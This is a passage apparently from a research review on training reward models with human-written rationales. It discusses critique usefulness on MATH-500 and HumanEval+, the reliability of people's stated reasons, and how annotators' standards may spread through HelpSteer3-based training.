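| GPT-5, thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |

On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro chose the right response less often than the other three models (62.7%, against 64.7% to 69.8%), yet its reasons supposedly failed less than a quarter as often as theirs. It may give better reasons when its verdict is right, but a simpler explanation is that it was judging its own reasons and tended to agree with them.

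### Judging critiques by their usefulness

Another way to test a critique is to give it to an editor and check whether the edited answer is better. For mathematics and code, a program can check the edited answer, so no human rationale is involved.

In the RM-NLHF version of this test, the trained reward model picked the two best answers from a 7-billion-parameter language model. This reward model and the version trained with outcome reward alone each wrote a critique of those two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a final answer using the two answers and one of the critiques, and was instructed to change only what the critique called for. Gemini could have solved most of the mathematics problems itself, but the final scores are low enough to suggest that it mostly followed this instruction.

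| Source of the critique | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 67.01% | 82.32% | 6.55% |
| RM-NLHF | 68.40% | 87.20% | 7.03% |

The largest gain, on HumanEval+, is 143 problems solved instead of 135. If the two versions differed on 16 problems and RM-NLHF solved 12 of those, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The gain may also come from better verdicts. A critique usually reveals which answer it favours, and the editor can keep that one. When RM-NLHF chose the best of eight answers without editing, its choices solved 141 of the problems, so the critiques and edits may have added only two. With the critiques from outcome reward, the editor solved fewer than 141, perhaps because those critiques sometimes favoured the worse answer.

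Li and colleagues ran a similar test with two open models as editors and found larger gains with EnGRICH than with outcome reward, RM-NLHF or the rationale-consistency method. But each reward model selected its own two answers from a shared set of eight, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gains include the effect of that selection. A cleaner test would use the same two answers for every reward model and remove any statement of which answer is better.

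Word counts give some evidence that doesn't depend on a reference. On HelpSteer3 validation pairs, RM-NLHF's critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the version trained with outcome reward. Words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. Wang and colleagues take this as a shift from superficial praise to specific criticism. But the scoring instructions may have contributed, because their rule for fatal errors would encourage harsh language no matter who wrote the references.

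These tests suggest that rewarding critiques makes them more useful, but they compare rewarded critiques with unrewarded ones, so they can't separate the effect of the human reasons from that of the stronger model. A small experiment could do that more directly, without any training. An editor would get the two responses from a HelpSteer3 pair with either the human rationale or an explanation by Qwen3.7-Max, and new annotators would compare the edited answers. If the human rationales led to better edits, they would contain something that Qwen3.7-Max couldn't supply.

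### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices and give plausible reasons instead. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

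Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the claim was too sweeping, and that researchers should ask when, rather than whether, people can report their reasons. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report what they are currently attending to more reliably than why they did something earlier.

HelpSteer3 is somewhere in between. Annotators wrote about each response before grading their preference, so the faults they had found should have been fresh in their minds. But they wrote the comparative reason after choosing, to justify the choice, and few people would admit that they had skimmed the longer answer. Length or position could have influenced these choices, much as position influenced the shoppers.

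A rationale can be useful even if it wasn't why the annotator made her choice. Suppose she chose A on the sunlight pair because it was short, and noticed the wrong unit only when she had to explain her choice. Her rationale still identifies a real error, and a reward model that learns to look for such errors will improve. But the rationale wouldn't be evidence of why she chose A, and a strong language model might have noticed the same error. Her preference for short answers would also still affect her labels on other pairs, where no rationale corrects it.

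Editing the responses would test how far stated reasons can be trusted. If the wrong unit decided the sunlight pair, correcting it should make B the winner, since the annotator counted B's extra detail in its favour. A researcher could correct the named fault in several hundred pairs and an unmentioned fault in several hundred others, then collect new preferences. The stated reasons would be informative if correcting the named faults reversed many more choices than correcting the unmentioned ones.

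Earlier research cautiously supports using human explanations even if they are imperfect. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) judges explanations in five large datasets by their effect on a model's predictions, and finds that they could help even where people in earlier studies had rated them as poor. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) report that explanations can improve data efficiency and accuracy, including on unfamiliar data, but that researchers rarely compare the methods.

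*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) suggests that telling a model more about a task may not help if the model can already work out the task from its input. This doubt is more pressing now because the experiments used RoBERTa, a language model far weaker than the ones that now write critiques. A current model presumably knows that a factual answer should have the right units, but it may not know how much a given error matters to people compared with, say, extra detail. Human reasons seem most likely to help by supplying that knowledge.

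### Whose standards spread?

In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues warn that preferences vary between regions and cultures, and that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not transfer well to data that reflects these differences.

Applying a few rationales to many pairs gives the annotators who wrote them more influence. Suppose that 12,000 of 60,000 pairs have one rationale each, and that one annotator labelled and explained 1,200 of those 12,000. An auxiliary model learns from the rationales and then scores critiques on the other 48,000 pairs. The annotator supplied 2% of the labels but 10% of the human reasons behind the process reward.

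HelpSteer3 had thousands of annotators, so no single person has that much weight in it. But they all followed NVIDIA's guidelines, and the filters removed the pairs they disagreed on most. The standards that spread from the dataset are therefore more likely to reflect the guidelines or the majority's view than one person's taste.

Researchers have only partly tested whether the gains come from the human reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues ranked models by how many human reasons they recovered, first on HelpSteer3 and then on creative-writing pairs that other people had annotated. The two rankings correlated at 0.85. That's reassuring, but the second ranking used only the 207 of 350 creative-writing pairs on which all three annotators agreed. A stronger model might also rank higher under almost any reasonable set of standards.

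Their training experiment is less encouraging, because most of the gain in recovered human reasons disappeared on creative writing. Both the subject and the annotators changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

Accuracy on other groups' labels did improve. WPB, the writing benchmark in the RM-NLHF experiments, comes from a paper on writing preferences across cultures. The process reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WPB from 53.25% to 55.21%. That gain is about as large as those on the other benchmarks, although 55% is still close to chance. EnGRICH also gained 3 to 5 points on WQ-Arena, where each label reflects a single person's choice. But neither paper breaks its results down by who made the choices, so agreement with a minority could have fallen even though the average rose.

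To measure the spread directly, a researcher could have two groups of people, for instance from different countries, explain their choices on the same pairs, and keep only the pairs on which both groups chose the same response. She would train one reward model on each group's rationales, with identical labels, and count how often the two models disagree on new pairs. To see how much disagreement to expect anyway, she would train two more models on rationales from random halves of one group. If the models disagreed on 9% of new pairs across groups and 5% within a group, the choice of group would account for about 4% of verdicts. Reading the pairs behind that difference would show which standards had spread.
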